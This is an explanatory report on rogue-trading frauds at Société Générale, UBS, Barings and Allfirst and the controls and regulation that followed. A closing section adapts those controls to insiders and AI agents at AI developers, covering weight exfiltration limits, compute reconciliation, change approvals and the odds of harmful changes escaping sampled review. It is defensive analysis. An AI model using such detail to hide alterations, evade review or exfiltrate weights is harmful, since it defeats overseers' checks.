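The rule will cause some needless reviews. Luck would push about 2.3% of unskilled traders over a $16 million threshold each quarter, or roughly five in 200. Skilled traders would exceed it more often and might resent the questions. Most could answer quickly by producing their trades, and the bank could raise the threshold for a trader whose past explanations had proved accurate.

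A trader can also avoid the test by reporting less profit. If Kerviel had declared only the €3 million that his authorised proprietary strategy earned, nobody would have had reason to question it, even while he held €30 billion of index futures.

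## Investigating a loss and assigning blame

On Sunday 20 January 2008, the day before European exchanges reopened, staff at Société Générale found that Jérôme Kerviel had committed the bank to a €49 billion bet on rising share prices. A bank in that situation has to stop the trader, establish what it owns and remove the risk within days. Deciding who was to blame can take years, and many of the people who help decide it have something to lose.

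### The first days

Before confronting the trader, the bank should cut off his or her access and tell brokers and clearing houses to refuse further orders. It should also copy the trading records, emails and telephone recordings before anyone starts correcting them. Société Générale relieved Kerviel of his duties on Monday 21 January, filed a criminal complaint that Friday and dismissed him on 12 February, according to the Paris court of appeal's ruling in *Kerviel c. Société générale* (2018).

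Someone independent of the desk then asks every broker, clearing house and counterparty for a full list of open trades. A confession can show where to look, but the trader may have forgotten some trades or still be hiding others. At Allfirst, this exercise turned up real options that John Rusnak had removed from the books.

The bank should tell its supervisor about the position before starting to close it, because a forced sale may disturb the market and the bank may need emergency funding. Société Générale told the Bank of France and the market regulator on Sunday, the government on Wednesday and the public on Thursday 24 January, when it also announced a plan to raise €5.5 billion in new capital. UBS disclosed its loss to the public faster in 2011, announcing a figure of about $2 billion the day after Kweku Adoboli confessed and raising it to $2.3 billion three days later.

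### Selling €49 billion in three days

Société Générale sold the position between 21 and 23 January. Every 1% fall in share prices cost the bank €490 million, and it had about €31 billion of capital. The table shows why a bank might hurry, using share indices with a daily volatility of 2% and a bank that sells equal amounts at each day's close. It leaves out the effect of the bank's own selling on prices.

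| | Sale over 3 days | Sale over 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold each day | €16.3bn | €3.3bn |
| Standard deviation of the result | €1.2bn | €2.3bn |
| Further loss in the worst 1% of cases | At least €2.8bn | At least €5.4bn |

Selling quickly reduces risk but usually gets a worse price. If selling in three days lowered the average price by an extra 2%, it would cost the bank about €1 billion more on average than a slower sale, but leave it roughly €1.5 billion better off in a very bad market. A bank that might not survive the worst outcome therefore has good reason to accept the lower price.

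The need for secrecy was another reason to sell quickly. If other traders had known that a bank had to sell €49 billion of futures, they could have sold first and bought back once the bank had pushed prices down. But anyone who bought Société Générale's shares during those three days paid a price that didn't reflect the loss. European rules let a company delay such news for a legitimate reason, as long as it can keep the news confidential and the delay doesn't mislead the public.

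Germany's DAX index fell about 7% on the Monday, and by Wednesday's close it was about 12% below its level on the previous Friday. Kerviel's defenders argue that the bank's own selling enlarged the loss. The timing partly supports them, because the DAX rose about 6% on the Thursday, after the selling had stopped. If the bank had still held the whole position and the other indices had risen as much, it would have recovered almost €3 billion. But nobody could have counted on that rebound, and the DAX was lower again by March. Share prices in Tokyo and Hong Kong had also dropped sharply before European exchanges opened on the Monday, so the bank's sales can't have started the fall.

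In *Societe Generale's position following the ruling of the Versailles Court of appeal*, the bank replied that the judges who reviewed the damages in 2016 had clearly approved how it closed the position. The same judges refused Kerviel's request for an independent expert to assess the loss, so they gave that approval without an outside check of the figures.

Philippe Houbé, who worked at Fimat, the brokerage arm that processed Kerviel's trades, believed the bank had added losses from American mortgages to Kerviel's account, according to Orange's analysis for the French news site Mediapart, *SocGen faces 2.2 bln tax break refund over its responsibility*. Market prices make a large addition unlikely. The DAX's average close fell about 13%, from roughly 7,700 while Kerviel was buying to just under 6,700 while the bank was selling. The reported loss of €6.4 billion is also 13% of Kerviel's €49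 billion position. This check is rough because Kerviel held other indices too, and it could miss an addition of a few hundred million euros. An independent expert with the clearing house's records could have settled the question.

### How to judge an inquiry

Much of what the public knows about these frauds comes from inquiries whose authors worked under tight restrictions. The three best-known reports compare as follows:

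| | Barings (1995) | Allfirst (2002) | Société Générale (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | The Board of Banking Supervision | An outside law firm and a consultancy | The bank's own inspectors |
| Who appointed them | The Chancellor of the Exchequer | The parent bank's board | The bank's Executive Committee |
| Time taken | About 5 months | About 1 month | About 4 months |
| People they could not question | Nick Leeson | Rusnak and the currency traders he dealt with | Kerviel's assistant and his former manager |
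| Main gaps | Documents in Singapore | The conduct of brokers and outside auditors | Responsibility beyond the desk and its immediate surroundings |

The Board of Banking Supervision belonged to the Bank of England, which had supervised Barings, so the Board's independent members judged the Bank's conduct without their colleagues from the Bank. This was better than letting the Bank judge itself, but critics could fairly ask why an outside body had not done the work.

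The Ludwig report on Allfirst was the most open about its limits. It told the boards that 30 days was too short for a comprehensive inquiry and called its findings preliminary. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group, which conducted the inquiry, interviewed about 55 current and former employees but could not compel anyone to speak. They chose not to interview PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside auditor, partly to avoid disrupting the audit then under way. The report is therefore good evidence about Allfirst's treasury but weak evidence about whether anyone outside the bank helped Rusnak.

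At Société Générale, the inspectors checked the bank's calculation of the loss and confirmed it, although they could not finish reconciling Kerviel's positions in individual shares. They found no sign that he had taken money for himself, but they had no power to examine accounts he might hold at other banks. Their conclusions about responsibility cover only Kerviel's desk and its immediate surroundings. Nobody had asked them to assess how the rest of the bank was run, so the executives who commissioned the report can't use it as proof that they ran the rest well.

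A report commissioned by a bank usually deserves more trust when it criticizes the bank than when it praises it. The Ludwig report gives 16 reasons why the loss at Allfirst went undetected and grew. One is that Rusnak was unusually clever and devious, another is that people at other firms may have helped him, and the remaining 14 are weaknesses at Allfirst and its parent. Those 14 would have undercut any attempt by the bank to blame Rusnak alone. The finding that nobody outside Allfirst's treasury knew of the fraud needs more caution, because the investigation had lasted a month and the report says only that nothing had come to the investigators' attention to suggest otherwise.

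Société Générale's tax rebate gave it an unusually large interest in how people explained its loss. Orange's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair* describes a May 2008 working paper by Cédric Bourgeois, a specialist assisting the prosecutors. Bourgeois thought the bank seemed particularly keen to establish that a complex fraud had defeated its controls, because the rebate depended on that. The bank called the paper a "supposed document" and denied knowing of it.

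Documents that criticise a bank need checking too. According to Bourgeois's paper, Kerviel bought more than a million Euro Stoxx futures and 150,000 DAX futures on 19 October 2007. At that month's prices, those contracts would have been worth over €70 billion, more than twice the position the inspectors reconstructed for the end of October. The totals may include futures he bought and sold repeatedly during the day, or they may be wrong.

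### The rulings on Kerviel

Kerviel's case went through the French courts for more than a decade:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Paris criminal court | Guilty, with five years in prison (two suspended), a lifelong ban from trading and €4.9bn in damages |
| October 2012 | Paris court of appeal | Upheld the conviction, the prison sentence and the damages |
| March 2014 | Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases | Upheld the conviction but annulled the damages |
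| 2016 | Paris employment tribunal | Awarded Kerviel about €455,000 for his dismissal and unpaid bonus |
| September 2016 | Versailles court of appeal | Cut the damages to €1m |
| September 2018 | Commission that reviews criminal convictions | Refused to reopen the case |
| December 2018 | Paris court of appeal | Cancelled the employment award |
| March 2021 | Cour de cassation | Rejected Kerviel's last appeal over his dismissal |

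Jérôme Kerviel's offences were breach of trust, fraudulently entering data in a computer system, forgery and using forged documents. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt de la Cour d'Appel* (2012) lists each of the seven forged emails. Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jerome Kerviel's damages* reports that he served five months in prison.

The damages fell because the highest court ruled in 2014 that judges had to take the bank's own faults into account. The Versailles judges accepted that the bank had lost €4.9 billion, but held Kerviel only partly responsible. They blamed management decisions that had put risk-taking and profitability first, and found that the bank's many faults had played a decisive part in causing the loss, according to passages that Kerviel's lawyers later put before the Cour de cassation (2021). Société Générale called the €1 million realistic given what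 Kerviel could afford to repay. The court may have chosen the sum for that reason, since about 0.02% of the loss can hardly be a measure of his share of the blame.

Kerviel's employment case depended on whether the bank knew what he was doing. Bloomberg's *Kerviel, Who Lost $5.6 Billion Trading, Loses $520,000 Case* (2018) reports that the tribunal found the bank had long known that Kerviel was exceeding his limits and had "tolerated" it. The appeal judges reversed this finding. They reasoned that a person can't be guilty of breach of trust if the victim knows about the abuse, so Kerviel's criminal conviction had already established that the bank didn't know. They also held that serious weaknesses in the bank's controls did not excuse him. They accepted that nobody had shown he intended to harm the bank, which put his misconduct in a lower legal category but did not entitle him to severance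 pay.

The employment rulings of 2018 and 2021 add little new evidence that the managers were ignorant, because the judges took that finding from the criminal case.

Kerviel's supporters say the criminal investigation was unsound. Nathalie Le Roy, the police officer who led it, later claimed that the bank had used her. She secretly recorded a magistrate from the prosecutor's office, Chantal de Leiris, saying that the bank had manipulated the whole inquiry. These are serious allegations from people close to the case, but the recorded remark is too general to show which evidence was false. The commission that refused a retrial found nothing new that could justify one.

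The tax dispute is still open. Darmanin's parliamentary question, *Question écrite n° 40390*, set out two conditions from French case law for deducting such a loss: the trader's superiors must not have been accomplices, and the company's control systems must not have failed. The 2016 ruling made the second condition difficult for Société Générale to meet. According to the bank's *Second Amendment to Universal Registration Document* (2026), the tax authorities have said they intend to challenge the deduction. They would send a formal demand only once the bank could use the loss to reduce its taxable income, which the bank does not expect for several years. It has set no money aside and says it would fight a demand in court. The bank's account is hard to reconcile with Orange's, in which the state had already refunded €1.69 billion in 2008 and about €500 million in 2009.

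### Adoboli and the Barings managers

In November 2012 a London jury convicted Kweku Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The judge sentenced him to seven years in prison, of which he served about half, and Britain deported him to Ghana in 2018. He had admitted the hidden trades but denied acting dishonestly, saying that UBS had pushed its traders to take risks and that colleagues knew about his secret store of profits. English juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so the acquittals don't show whether the jurors believed him about his colleagues.

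At Barings, only Leeson went to prison. He pleaded guilty in Singapore in December 1995 to deceiving the bank's auditors and cheating the exchange, and was sentenced to six and a half years. The British government asked the courts to ban several of his superiors from running companies. In 1998 a High Court judge banned Leeson's direct boss, Ron Baker, for six years; the settlements director, Tony Gamby, for five; and the deputy chairman, Andrew Tuckey, for four. Other directors accepted bans without a full trial.

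The three were banned for incompetence, and the government did not accuse them of dishonesty, so the bans do not support the theory that London secretly approved of Leeson's trading. The judge held that directors may delegate work and trust the people who do it, but must still supervise them. By that standard, Baker's belief that the profits were genuine was no defence, because his job included finding out how Leeson made them.

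### Is "rogue trader" a fair label?

Critics of the label "rogue trader" think it protects institutions that reward the conduct until it loses money. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, among others, argues that trading firms profit from the same appetite for risk that leads some traders to break the rules. The best evidence for this view comes from judges and the banks' own records. The Versailles court attributed the weak controls at Société Générale to management's choices, and a manager at UBS congratulated Adoboli on a profit from a position far over his limit.

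Critics also cite the bank's margin payments. The head of surveillance at the Eurex exchange told investigators that the bank must have been aware of Kerviel's positions because it made these payments. Claire Dumas, then in charge of operational risk at Société Générale, testified that a daily comparison with outside records had shown no differences in Kerviel's futures. Orange takes this to mean that the bank knew exactly what he held. Her testimony does show that the real futures were in the bank's records, and anyone who looked at them without the false hedges could have seen their size. But the staff who paid the margin didn't know whose account it was, and a figure can be in a department's records for months without anyone there understanding it.

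Those who defend the label "rogue trader" first point out that Kerviel, Rusnak and Leeson all forged documents to support false entries. They would have had little reason to do this if everyone who mattered had already approved. A manager could have tolerated the risks while the trader lied only to control staff, and Kerviel's former manager did tolerate small bets. But the same manager had reprimanded him over the Allianz shares, so Kerviel had good reason to think that much larger positions would get him into trouble.

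The critics have more trouble explaining why many traders worked under the same bonuses and weak controls without, as far as anyone knows, hiding anything. Société Générale's inspectors found no similar case among the 315 employees they reviewed. The bank was checking its own staff, so the result is not conclusive, but a sizeable hidden position should have been easier to find once people were looking for one. At National Australia Bank, junior colleagues of the four options traders reported them. In *Kerviel case* (2016), Société Générale admits weaknesses in its controls but insists that they failed because of Kerviel's deliberate fraud.

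The term "rogue trader" fairly describes someone who forges documents to hide unauthorised positions, but it does little to explain the size of the loss. By the end of February 2007, after the first seven alerts, Kerviel had already deceived the bank, but his hidden position in index futures was only €2.6 billion. If the bank had found it then and lost 13% on it, as it did the following January, it would have lost about €340 million. The other €6 billion of the January loss came from positions he could build because nobody checked his answers for almost 11 more months.

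## Making banks and their managers answerable

Courts and inquiries assigned blame for the losses at Société Générale and UBS after the money had gone. Supervisors try to change how banks act before a loss, mainly through guidance, capital requirements and personal responsibility for managers. Guidance identifies where a bank's controls may be weak. Capital requirements affect how large a loss the bank can absorb and, in some countries, what the loss costs it afterwards. Personal responsibility puts pressure on managers, who can otherwise keep their jobs and bonuses after a failure that costs shareholders billions.

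### Guidance after Société Générale

In the weeks after Société Générale disclosed its loss, FSA supervisors spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. On 11 March 2008 the FSA published 17 questions and recommendations in issue 25 of its newsletter, Market Watch, according to *FSA releases systems and controls questions on SG rogue trading incident*. They covered the separation of traders from support staff, two-week holidays, suspense accounts and passwords. According to Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*, banks should also analyse large first-day profits and any cancelled trades that had a big effect on results.

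The FSA went further in a later issue, number 29. According to *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*, the FSA suggested investigating large differences between margin calls and changes in a position's value, replacing month-end checks with daily ones, and regularly testing controls for fraud. The first two measures would have addressed gaps that Jérôme Kerviel had used.

UBS took the advice seriously. In July 2008 its operational risk staff reviewed the bank's exposure to rogue trading with the newsletter in hand. They found no weakness that a trader could systematically exploit over a long period. Kweku Adoboli began hiding trades that December. The review did raise four concerns, which the bank revisited in December 2010. The FSA's notice makes it possible to compare its conclusions with the state of the controls in summer 2011:

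| Concern in July 2008 | UBS's view in December 2010 | Summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | New supervision software had improved this | The futures report did not work until 26 August |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | The software had improved this too | The desk's new supervisor did not receive the report on fund trades |
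| Support staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had dealt with it | Staff still cleared breaks on a trader's word |
| Exchange-traded funds might need a separate review because they were complex | Unnecessary, because a recent audit had covered the desk | That desk lost $2.3 billion |

UBS had therefore identified most of the relevant problems three years beforehand, but it wrongly concluded that it had solved them. The FSA had also seen the 2008 findings and was satisfied with the bank's plans.

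Internal auditors also came close to identifying the problem. In June 2010 they found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed, and that Compliance did not monitor how supervisors used the software that flagged irregularities. The auditors rated these findings medium risk, so the board's committees did not see them and the auditors could close them on documentary evidence, without testing the remedy. In July 2011 they reported a more serious problem with responsibility for checking the data behind the alerts. The deadline for fixing it was 31 December, more than three months after the fraud was discovered.

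The Reserve Bank of Australia reports that, after Barings collapsed, the Board of Banking Supervision wanted the Bank of England to meet regularly with the chairmen of large banks' audit committees. Such meetings would not have helped at UBS, because the findings of June 2010 never reached the audit committee and its chairman could not have passed them on.

UBS had also had an earlier warning in its own business. In 2009 the FSA fined it £8 million over its London wealth management arm, where employees had made up to 50 unauthorised trades a day in currencies and precious metals, according to *Unauthorised trading costs UBS £50 million*. The FSA later found that UBS had not properly considered whether other parts of the branch had the same weaknesses.

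The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million for the failures of 2011. It started from £42.4 million, which was 15% of the trading division's annual revenue, and took off 30% because UBS settled early. The fine was about 2% of the trading loss, so the threat of a fine can have given the bank very little extra reason to avoid such a loss.

In October 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which coordinated the EU's national supervisors, issued its own *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*. They contain five principles on governance, ten on internal controls and two on reporting. MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010) reports that banks had to enforce limits on each trader, record telephone trades and install warnings of breaches, but that after industry comments they did not need systems for "push-button" audits.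 In *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*, an operational risk manager at Royal Bank of Canada called the guidelines a "starting point" that left national regulators "wiggle room". The regulators had until 30 June 2011 to apply them, and Adoboli's desk started exceeding its new limits at about that time.

UBS is a single case, and other London banks may have used the same advice to stop a trader early, without any publicity.

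### Capital for operational losses

A bank's capital is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before its lenders and depositors suffer. Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, first required banks to hold capital specifically for operational risk. The simplest method set this capital at a fixed share of a bank's gross income. Another applied a separate percentage to the income of each business line, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision explains. With permission, a bank could instead use its own model to estimate a loss so large that it should occur only once in 1,000 years. Such models relied on past losses, which are a poor guide to extreme ones.

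The Committee has since abolished the models. Under the rules in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, a bank starts with its business indicator, a measure of size based on three years of interest, fees and trading results. It takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €10 billion, this gives:

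€1bn × 12% + €9bn × 15% = €1.47bn

The bank then multiplies this amount, the business indicator component (BIC), by a number that depends on its past losses:

Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1. The table assumes that the €10 billion bank keeps the same BIC.

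| Losses over ten years | Yearly average | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €0 | 0.54 | €0.80bn |
| €98m every year | €98m | €1.47bn | 1.00 | €1.47bn |
| The same, plus one loss of €4.9bn | €588m | €8.82bn | 1.78 | €2.61bn |
| The same, plus two losses of €4.9bn | €1,078m | €16.17bn | 2.14 | €3.15bn |

A loss the size of Société Générale's raises the bank's capital requirement by €1.14 billion, so the bank has to fund that much of its business with shareholders' money instead of cheaper debt. If that costs an extra 8% a year, the total is about €91 million a year, or €0.9 billion over the ten years for which the loss counts, which is less than a fifth of the original loss. The extra requirement also takes effect just when the bank is short of capital.

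Under the rules, a market loss on an unauthorised position counts as an operational loss, so the bank can't leave it out by blaming market movements. Large losses held in a suspense account count too. A bank may ask its supervisor to exclude a loss that is no longer relevant, for example because it has sold the business. Closing the rogue trader's desk should rarely justify an exclusion, because supervisors have to consider whether the same cause could produce a loss elsewhere in the bank.

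Many countries have nevertheless fixed the multiplier at 1, so that past losses don't affect a bank's requirement. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Canada, Switzerland and Singapore among those that use loss history, and India has issued rules that would do so. Australia and the European Union ignore it, and Britain will do the same from January 2027. In the United States, a 2023 proposal would have let past losses raise a bank's requirement but never lower it. Regulators dropped the multiplier from a new proposal in March 2026, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The final American rules were still pending on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said it expected to complete them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

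A hidden loss today would therefore trigger the multiplier at UBS in Switzerland but not at Société Générale in France. Even without the multiplier, a loss could raise the requirement, because operational losses also count as expenses in the business indicator. For the €10 billion bank, a €4.9 billion loss could raise it by at most about €245 million, for three years.

ORX summarises three reasons that Britain's PRA gave for its choice: capital rises more slowly as losses grow, as the last row of the table shows; rare, enormous losses are poor predictors of later ones; and a loss from nine years ago may come from a business that has since changed completely. The PRA prefers to set extra requirements for individual banks. Its arguments about forecasting are good, but its choice leaves the basic requirement the same for a bank with excellent controls and an equally large one with terrible controls.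 Any incentive to improve then depends on the supervisor's judgement. The €1.47 billion also would not cover a €4.9 billion loss, so the bank would have to draw on capital it held against other risks.

### Naming the responsible manager

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016. A bank needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a top post, such as chief executive or head of risk. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how its business is divided among the senior managers. Below that level, the bank itself certifies every year that staff who could cause serious harm, including traders, are fit for their jobs.

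If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the senior manager in charge of the area where it happened, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

A responsibilities map would have been useful at Barings, where two managers each thought the other supervised Nick Leeson's daily trading. At UBS, the duty to take reasonable steps might have led the head of the new division to check that supervision reports had moved with the desk. But an executive can meet that duty even if the controls fail. A UBS executive could have cited the 2008 and 2010 reviews as evidence that the bank had looked for rogue traders and dealt with the weaknesses it found, and a regulator might have struggled to prove these steps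 unreasonable.

British banks must also defer part of senior managers' bonuses for several years, and be able to cancel the deferred part or reclaim money already paid. In October 2025 regulators shortened the minimum deferral for senior managers to four years. Kerviel and Adoboli were caught sooner than that, but John Rusnak went undetected at Allfirst for about five years. Once a bonus has been paid, the bank has to recover money the manager may have spent, which is much harder than refusing to pay it.

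Regulators have imposed few public penalties under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier before a disastrous computer migration. Neither case involved hidden trading.

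The fraud at Macquarie's London branch is a closer test. The regime covers the branches of foreign banks, as the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) confirms, and was in force throughout the 20 months of false trades. In 2024 the FCA fined the branch and banned the trader, but announced no penalty for a senior manager. The regime did not prevent the concealment, though it is impossible to say whether managers would have been even slower to uncover it otherwise.

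In a 2020 PRA survey, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms have an incentive to give their supervisor a positive answer, and the survey did not measure losses.

Australia began a similar regime for its largest banks in 2018 and replaced it in March 2024 with the Financial Accountability Regime. Executives there must also take reasonable steps, and banks must generally defer at least 40% of executives' variable pay for four years. Regulators can disqualify an executive, but parliament left out fines for individuals who merely fail in these duties. Australia also has no annual certification of traders. It therefore relies more than Britain on the threat to pay and careers, though the difference may be small in practice because Britain fines so few people.

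### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government and its regulators set out to halve the burden of the regime. HM Treasury received 58 responses, which it summarises in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Firms complained that annual certification meant thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought certification encouraged responsibility below the top level. The government decided to remove certification from the statute and to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval.

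The first rule changes took effect on 24 April 2026. Firms now have up to six months to report changes to responsibilities, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. UBS discovered its loss about five months after Adoboli's desk changed divisions. Under the new timetable, a regulator might not hear about a similar reorganisation until after the fraud was over, although the bank would still have to know who was in charge.

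On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA estimates would save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026)). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that letting firms notify regulators of appointments could let in unsuitable people. The legislation was at committee stage in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

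Rogue trading alone is a weak reason to keep certification. The UBS loss was about £1.5 billion, so certification would have to prevent one such loss every six or seven years to justify its cost of £229.9 million a year. Britain has had two very large cases since 1995, Barings and UBS. Certification might not have stopped Adoboli, since UBS thought well enough of him to put him on a management programme while he was hiding trades. The regime also exists to prevent other misconduct, such as selling customers unsuitable products, and that may justify its cost.

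### Have large hidden losses become rarer?

Four banks among the main cases each lost more than $1 billion: Barings, Daiwa, Société Générale and UBS. They discovered those losses in the 17 years from 1995 to 2011, or about one every four years. In the 15 years since, no bank has publicly reported a loss that large from a trader's hidden position. If such losses still occurred at random at the old rate, the chance of a 15-year gap would be about 3%.

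The calculation behind this apparent progress is fragile. The 17-year period begins and ends with a case, which exaggerates the old rate. Counting from 1980 gives one case every eight years and raises the chance of the gap to about 15%. The change is also smaller if JPMorgan's $6.2 billion loss in 2012 counts as rogue trading. And a trader could be hiding growing losses now, as Toshihide Iguchi did at Daiwa for 11 years.

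Even if the decline is real, it is hard to credit it to any of the three tools. Over the same period banks also automated confirmations, sent more trades through clearing houses and cut back trading on their own account. The British regime for senior managers began five years into the gap. In October 2025 the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, published a statement of good practice that accepted that the risk continues despite heavy spending on controls (Lambert, 2025, *FMSB Issues Good Practice Statement on Unauthorised Trading*).

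The complaint that rules produce paperwork is strongest where a supervisor accepts a document as proof that a control works. Some paperwork is useful and takes little work, such as a list of who supervises each desk. UBS had reviews, training and closed audit findings, but it could probably have learned more in December 2010 from a single dummy futures trade, the kind of fraud test the FSA had suggested.

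## Applying these controls to trusted insiders at AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI face a problem much like the banks'. A few highly productive employees can copy or change systems worth billions of dollars, the company profits from their speed, and colleagues struggle to check their work as fast as they produce it. The most sensitive asset is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

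AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the work that someone has to check. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff at the AI developer Anthropic heavily use an unreleased model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) includes a critic's claim that Anthropic's Claude models now "lead" 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

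A rogue insider could steal model weights, use the company's computers for an unapproved training run, or secretly alter a model that other people trust. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of an extreme version of the last danger, in which a company's leaders or a few employees could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that governments and armies later adopt.

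Some of the controls in the table are proposals from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett. The rest are inferences from the bank cases and remain largely untested at AI developers.

| Bank control | Equivalent at an AI developer | Basis |
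|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One person changes a model, another approves the change, and neither can edit the log | Developers already review code; the locked log is an inference |
| Reconciliation | Finance compares computing bills with registered training runs | Inference |
| Limits | Few people can reach the weights, and little data can leave | Nevo and colleagues; the computing budgets are an inference |
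| Leave and rotation | Custody of the weights passes to someone else | Inference |
| Following up alerts | An outside record supports the explanation | Inference |
| Questioning profits | Another team reproduces a surprising result | Inference |
| Internal audit | Auditors report to the board | Schuett |

### Separating changes from approvals

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 in the morning, bypassing the company's review process. Users noticed quickly because the change was crude, but a subtle change to the model's weights could go unnoticed for much longer.

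To make such a change harder, a developer could require a written request for every change to a model's training data, code or instructions, and approval from a second person whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date. The system would run only the approved version and record each step in a log that neither person can edit. Before release, someone else would compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint from the approved run. This would expose a swapped model, but not a harmful change that the second person had approved without understanding it.

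Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists reviews of code changes among its safeguards. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and a person can properly examine 20, the company would need 50 full-time reviewers to check them all. It could instead have people examine every change to permissions, logging or the scores that reward a model in training, plus a random 5% of the rest. An insider who made one harmful change outside those categories would have a 95% chance of escaping the sample, but one who made 20 would have only a 36% chance that all of them escaped.

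AI models can also review changes, but one person might then launch both the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it. That would repeat Nick Leeson's arrangement in Singapore. The approval system should count an agent and the person who launched it as the same party.

### Reconciling computing bills with training runs

A developer that rents computing power receives a usage record from its supplier, much as a bank receives statements from a clearing house. Researchers should register each run before it starts, giving its purpose, owner, starting model and expected computing time. The supplier then sends its usage figures directly to finance staff, who compare them with the register.

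Suppose a developer rents 100,000 AI chips for a week, or 16.8 million chip-hours:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Registered training runs | 10.0m |
| Registered experiments | 3.5m |
| Serving customers | 2.4m |
| Idle or under repair | 0.6m |
| **Total explained** | **16.5m** |
| **Supplier's bill** | **16.8m** |
| **Unexplained** | **0.3m** |

The break of 300,000 chip-hours is less than 2% of the bill, but it is more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, it comes to about 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

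Small alterations are much harder to find this way. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. Retraining a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 4,200 chip-hours. That is one four-thousandth of the weekly total, yet it could be enough to change how the model behaves on a chosen subject. Margin payments grow with a trader's position, but a dangerous change to a model can require very little computing. Staff should therefore also account for every time someone loads the weights for training, however short the run.

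An insider could hide extra work inside a registered run by overstating the computing time the run needs. Finance staff can use the same rule of thumb to check the estimate roughly. A developer with its own data centres has no supplier's bill, so people outside the research teams should keep the usage records.

### Limiting access and rotating custody

Nevo and colleagues set out five levels of security for model weights. A RAND newsletter summarises some steps that developers can take immediately, including cutting the number of people with access, setting up insider threat programmes and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

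Developers describe some similar measures. In 2024 OpenAI said it required several people to approve access to sensitive resources such as weights, and that permissions could expire automatically. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to weights and that it was limiting how fast data could leave its systems. But the security standard it adopted that month was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already had lasting access to the systems that process weights, or could request it. These employees most resemble traders. Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy.

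Limits on outgoing data can make stealing a model's weights much slower. Two trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send in about 27 minutes. If each account can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 200 days. An insider with five accounts would need only 40 days, so the company also needs a limit on the combined total. It can set computing budgets in the same way, counting everything a person's agents use against that person's budget.

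Rotating the custodians of model weights could work like a trader's leave. A new custodian would take over the keys, list every copy of the weights and find out who uses each one. Meanwhile, the company would suspend the previous custodian's access and stop or reassign any agents still running under that person's name. John Rusnak kept trading while on holiday from Allfirst, and an agent could similarly keep acting for its owner without the owner logging in.

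Attendance records are a poor substitute. In 2024, US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. They alleged that a colleague had scanned his badge to make it look as if he was at the office when he was in China.

Rotating staff would probably achieve less at an AI developer than it does in a bank. A trader has to keep working to hide a fictitious trade, but an insider who has already stolen a copy of a model or finished altering one has nothing to maintain, so a stand-in might notice nothing suspicious.

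### Checking before closing an alert

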